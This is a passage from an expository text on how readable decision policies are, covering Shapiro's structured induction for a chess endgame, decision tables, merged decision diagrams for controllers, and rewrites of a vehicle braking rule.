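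Shapiro solved the problem with structured induction, which he had developed with Tim Niblett. An expert first lists the features of a position that matter. A programmer writes code for the simple ones, and the expert divides the others into subproblems with features of their own. ID3 then learns a small tree for each subproblem, starting at the bottom, and each finished tree serves as a single test in the tree above it. Shapiro allowed no more than seven features per subproblem and no more than a screenful of code per feature. In plain words, his top-level tree is:

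```
if White can safely capture the rook:             won
else if Black can delay the pawn's promotion:     not won
else if Black controls the promotion square:      not won
else if White is in stalemate:                    not won
else if Black threatens a delayed skewer:         not won
else:                                             won
```

(In a skewer, the rook attacks the king and then captures the piece behind it.)

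For comparison, ID3 also learned 50 trees directly from all the basic features, without subproblems. Both approaches classified every position correctly.

| | With subproblems | Without subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 9, at four levels | 1 |
| Nodes | 108 | 95.6 on average |
| Examples needed | 61 | About 170 |
| Cost of running it | Higher | 15.5% lower on average |

The trees without subproblems do better on both node count and running time, but Shapiro considered them less understandable. This was his own judgement, supported by the experts' approval of each small tree as he built it. Debugging provided some further evidence. When a complete database of positions became available, he found 15 errors in the version with subproblems and corrected them in two hours. Errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about twenty times as long. However, he knew the program well and was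 using a new tool that printed the question and answer for each test, so the subproblems may explain only part of the improvement.

The node count also omits what the expert contributed. ID3 built 66 trees from the same 61 examples without the subproblems, and on average they classified only 72.1% of positions correctly, compared with 62% for always answering "won".

### Questions a player can answer

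The tests in Shapiro's readable solution also involve computation that the solution itself doesn't show. The features take roughly 350 statements of C code in all, and checking whether the rook can safely attack a square from which it would give checkmate takes 41. But a chess player can answer such questions by looking at the board, just as a person can find the ball by looking at the screen.

His easier problem, a king and pawn against a king, shows that dividing a task into named parts isn't enough to make a solution readable. He counted 83 nodes in that solution, in six trees that are each a simple chain, but found it harder to understand than the 108-node solution to the harder problem. For the easier problem, he had a database of correct answers from the start, so whenever a feature failed on a few positions, the programmers could alter its code to fix them. The features became cumbersome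 and no longer matched ideas that a player would recognize. The harder problem had no such database, so the expert had to be able to judge each feature.

Leaving out a redundant test can make an explanation worse. ID3 omitted the question "Is White in checkmate?" from the top-level tree because other tests covered those positions. The tree correctly classifies two positions where White is checkmated as ones White can't win, but its explanation is something else, such as a delay to the pawn. Adding the question would take two more nodes and change none of the classifications, but it would give players the right explanation.

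The reverse happens in the subproblem about White being in check. It repeats the top-level tree's test of whether White can safely capture the rook, so the second test never decides a position. Deleting it would save two nodes, but anyone reading the subproblem alone would then have to remember that the top-level tree had already ruled out the capture.

### Tables and early exits

A long policy can be readable if people don't have to read all of it. In Shapiro's solution, the subproblem about threats of checkmate first tests whether the rook can safely attack a mating square. In 99.1% of the positions that reach this subproblem, the rook cannot, and the other four tests are unnecessary. Similarly, the subproblem about a white king on the promotion square ends after its first test in 98.2% of cases.

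Shapiro reports how many positions leave the trees at each test, which works out to an average of about 9 basic tests per position, while the longest conceivable path has 41. This average treats all legal positions as equally likely, which they aren't in real games. An auditor would also still have to read the rare cases. But a player with an ordinary position can skip most of the material, and the subproblems' names show what they are skipping.

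Tables can have the same advantage. Suppose a vehicle chooses its following distance from a table with 12 speed bands and 4 road surfaces. The table has 48 entries, and a tree with one leaf for each would have 95 nodes. Anyone can find an entry by its row and column. If the distances increase with speed and with slipperiness, an auditor can also spot a suspicious entry, such as a shorter distance on ice than on snow, without studying the rest.

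Arranging the same numbers in a random order would keep the count at 48 but make both tasks much harder. In 1977, Don Beal wrote a decision table of 48 rules for the endgame with a king and pawn against a king. Shapiro calls it correct, fast and compact but completely opaque to human inspection. So a decision table isn't automatically readable, although participants in the study by Huysmans and colleagues did well with them. Checking a policy by eye, as described for road surfaces, depends on an order the reader already knows.

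### Merging repeated branches

Decision diagrams shorten a tree by storing repeated parts once. In this policy, the vehicle brakes if an obstacle is near or is getting closer, and how hard it brakes depends on whether the road is wet:

```
Tree                              Diagram

if near:                          Start: near?
    if wet:  brake gently             yes -> B,  no -> A
    else:    brake hard           A: closing?
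else:                                 yes -> B,  no -> keep speed
    if closing:                   B: wet?
        if wet:  brake gently         yes -> brake gently
        else:    brake hard           no  -> brake hard
    else:        keep speed
```

The tree has 9 nodes (4 tests and 5 leaves), and the diagram has 6 (3 tests and 3 leaves). Tracing a decision takes the same tests in both, but perhaps slightly more effort in the diagram, because the reader has to jump to B instead of reading on.

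Editing is easier in the diagram, because an engineer who wants a different action on wet roads has to change only B and can't forget a second copy. Working backwards is harder in the diagram, because B can follow from either "near" or "closing", while each leaf of the tree has only one path leading to it. A large diagram with 39 tests and 2 leaves can contain over a million paths, each 20 tests long.

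Whether the merged version is easier to audit probably depends on what the shared node means. Here, reaching B means there is danger ahead, so a reader can treat "near or closing" as one idea and needn't remember which was true. If the paths into a shared node have nothing in common that a person could name, the reader has to either list them all or accept the node without knowing when the policy uses it.

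After merging a tree's repeated parts into a predicate decision diagram, Chakraborty and colleagues shrink the diagram in three more steps. They try other fixed orders for the tests, then delete impossible branches, such as one where the temperature is at most 19 degrees but not at most 20. Finally, they simplify the diagram by requiring it to match the original policy only in the states the policy covers.

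The table gives the number of tests for some of their 25 controllers, not counting leaves:

| Controller | Tree | Diagram before the later steps | Final diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10rooms | 8,648 | 1,332 | 344 |
| traffic_30m | 6,286 | 11,088 | 2,350 |
| cartpole | 126 | 206 | 126 |
| blocksworld.5 | 617 | 2,646 | 796 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 85,685 | 1,304,402 | 72,192 |

The final diagrams were 16% smaller than the trees on average (geometric mean), but only about 4% smaller without 10rooms. The third column shows the effect of a fixed order, which made the first version of the pnueli-zuck.5 diagram 15 times as large as the tree.

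In the final 10rooms diagram, 211 of the 344 tests have at least two paths leading into them. The researchers regard this sharing as helpful because it reveals decisions that different situations have in common. But their experiments measure size and sharing, not whether an engineer would recognize what the situations have in common. Reading 344 tests, even with many arrows between them, is more realistic than reading 8,648. For controllers whose diagram and tree are similar in size, the tree seems the safer choice because its paths are easier to follow backwards.

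The last simplification step may make the diagram behave differently from the original tree in states outside the policy's table, because the algorithm can choose whatever action saves nodes there. This also matters to an auditor, because a faulty sensor could report such a state, and the resulting action may have no justification except that it saved nodes.

### Two rewrites of a braking rule

Rewriting a policy can change its readability without changing its behaviour. When one of Shapiro's chess features grew to 55 lines of C, he divided it into five named features connected by a small tree. The five totalled 61 lines, none longer than 21, and he found the result easier to understand.

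The same can happen on a smaller scale. This policy makes a vehicle brake if the gap ahead is shorter than its stopping distance:

```
Original
if gap < speed * 1.5 + speed * speed / 10:  brake
else:                                       keepSpeed

Named values
reactionDistance = speed * 1.5
brakingDistance  = speed * speed / 10
if gap < reactionDistance + brakingDistance:  brake
else:                                         keepSpeed

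Merged arithmetic
if 10 * gap < speed * (speed + 15):  brake
else:                                keepSpeed
```

The third version multiplies both sides of the original condition by 10 and takes out the common factor. Apart from rounding differences, all three versions give the same action at every speed and gap.

| Version | Lines | Nodes | Arithmetic operations per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 14 | 4 |
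| Named values | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Merged arithmetic | 2 | 12 | 3 |

The node counts include two nodes for each assignment, one for the equals sign and one for the new name.

The merged version may well be the quickest for tracing a single decision. At a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 60 metres, the reader compares 600 with 20 × 35 = 700 and finds that the vehicle brakes. With named values, the reader calculates a reaction distance of 30 metres and a braking distance of 40 metres, then compares the gap with 70. This takes one more operation, but the reader also learns that the vehicle would stop 10 metres too late.

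No study has tested these three versions, so only the example supports the claim that names help here. Names can also slow readers down, as they did in Lage's experiments, but most drivers already know what a reaction distance is.

The difference is clearest when someone has to maintain the policy. The original formula uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, so the braking distance is speed² / (2 × 5). If worn brakes reduce the deceleration to 4, an engineer working on the version with named values changes the 10 in `brakingDistance` to 8. In the merged version, the engineer has to change the 10 to 8 and also the 15 to 12, even though the driver's reaction time hasn't changed.
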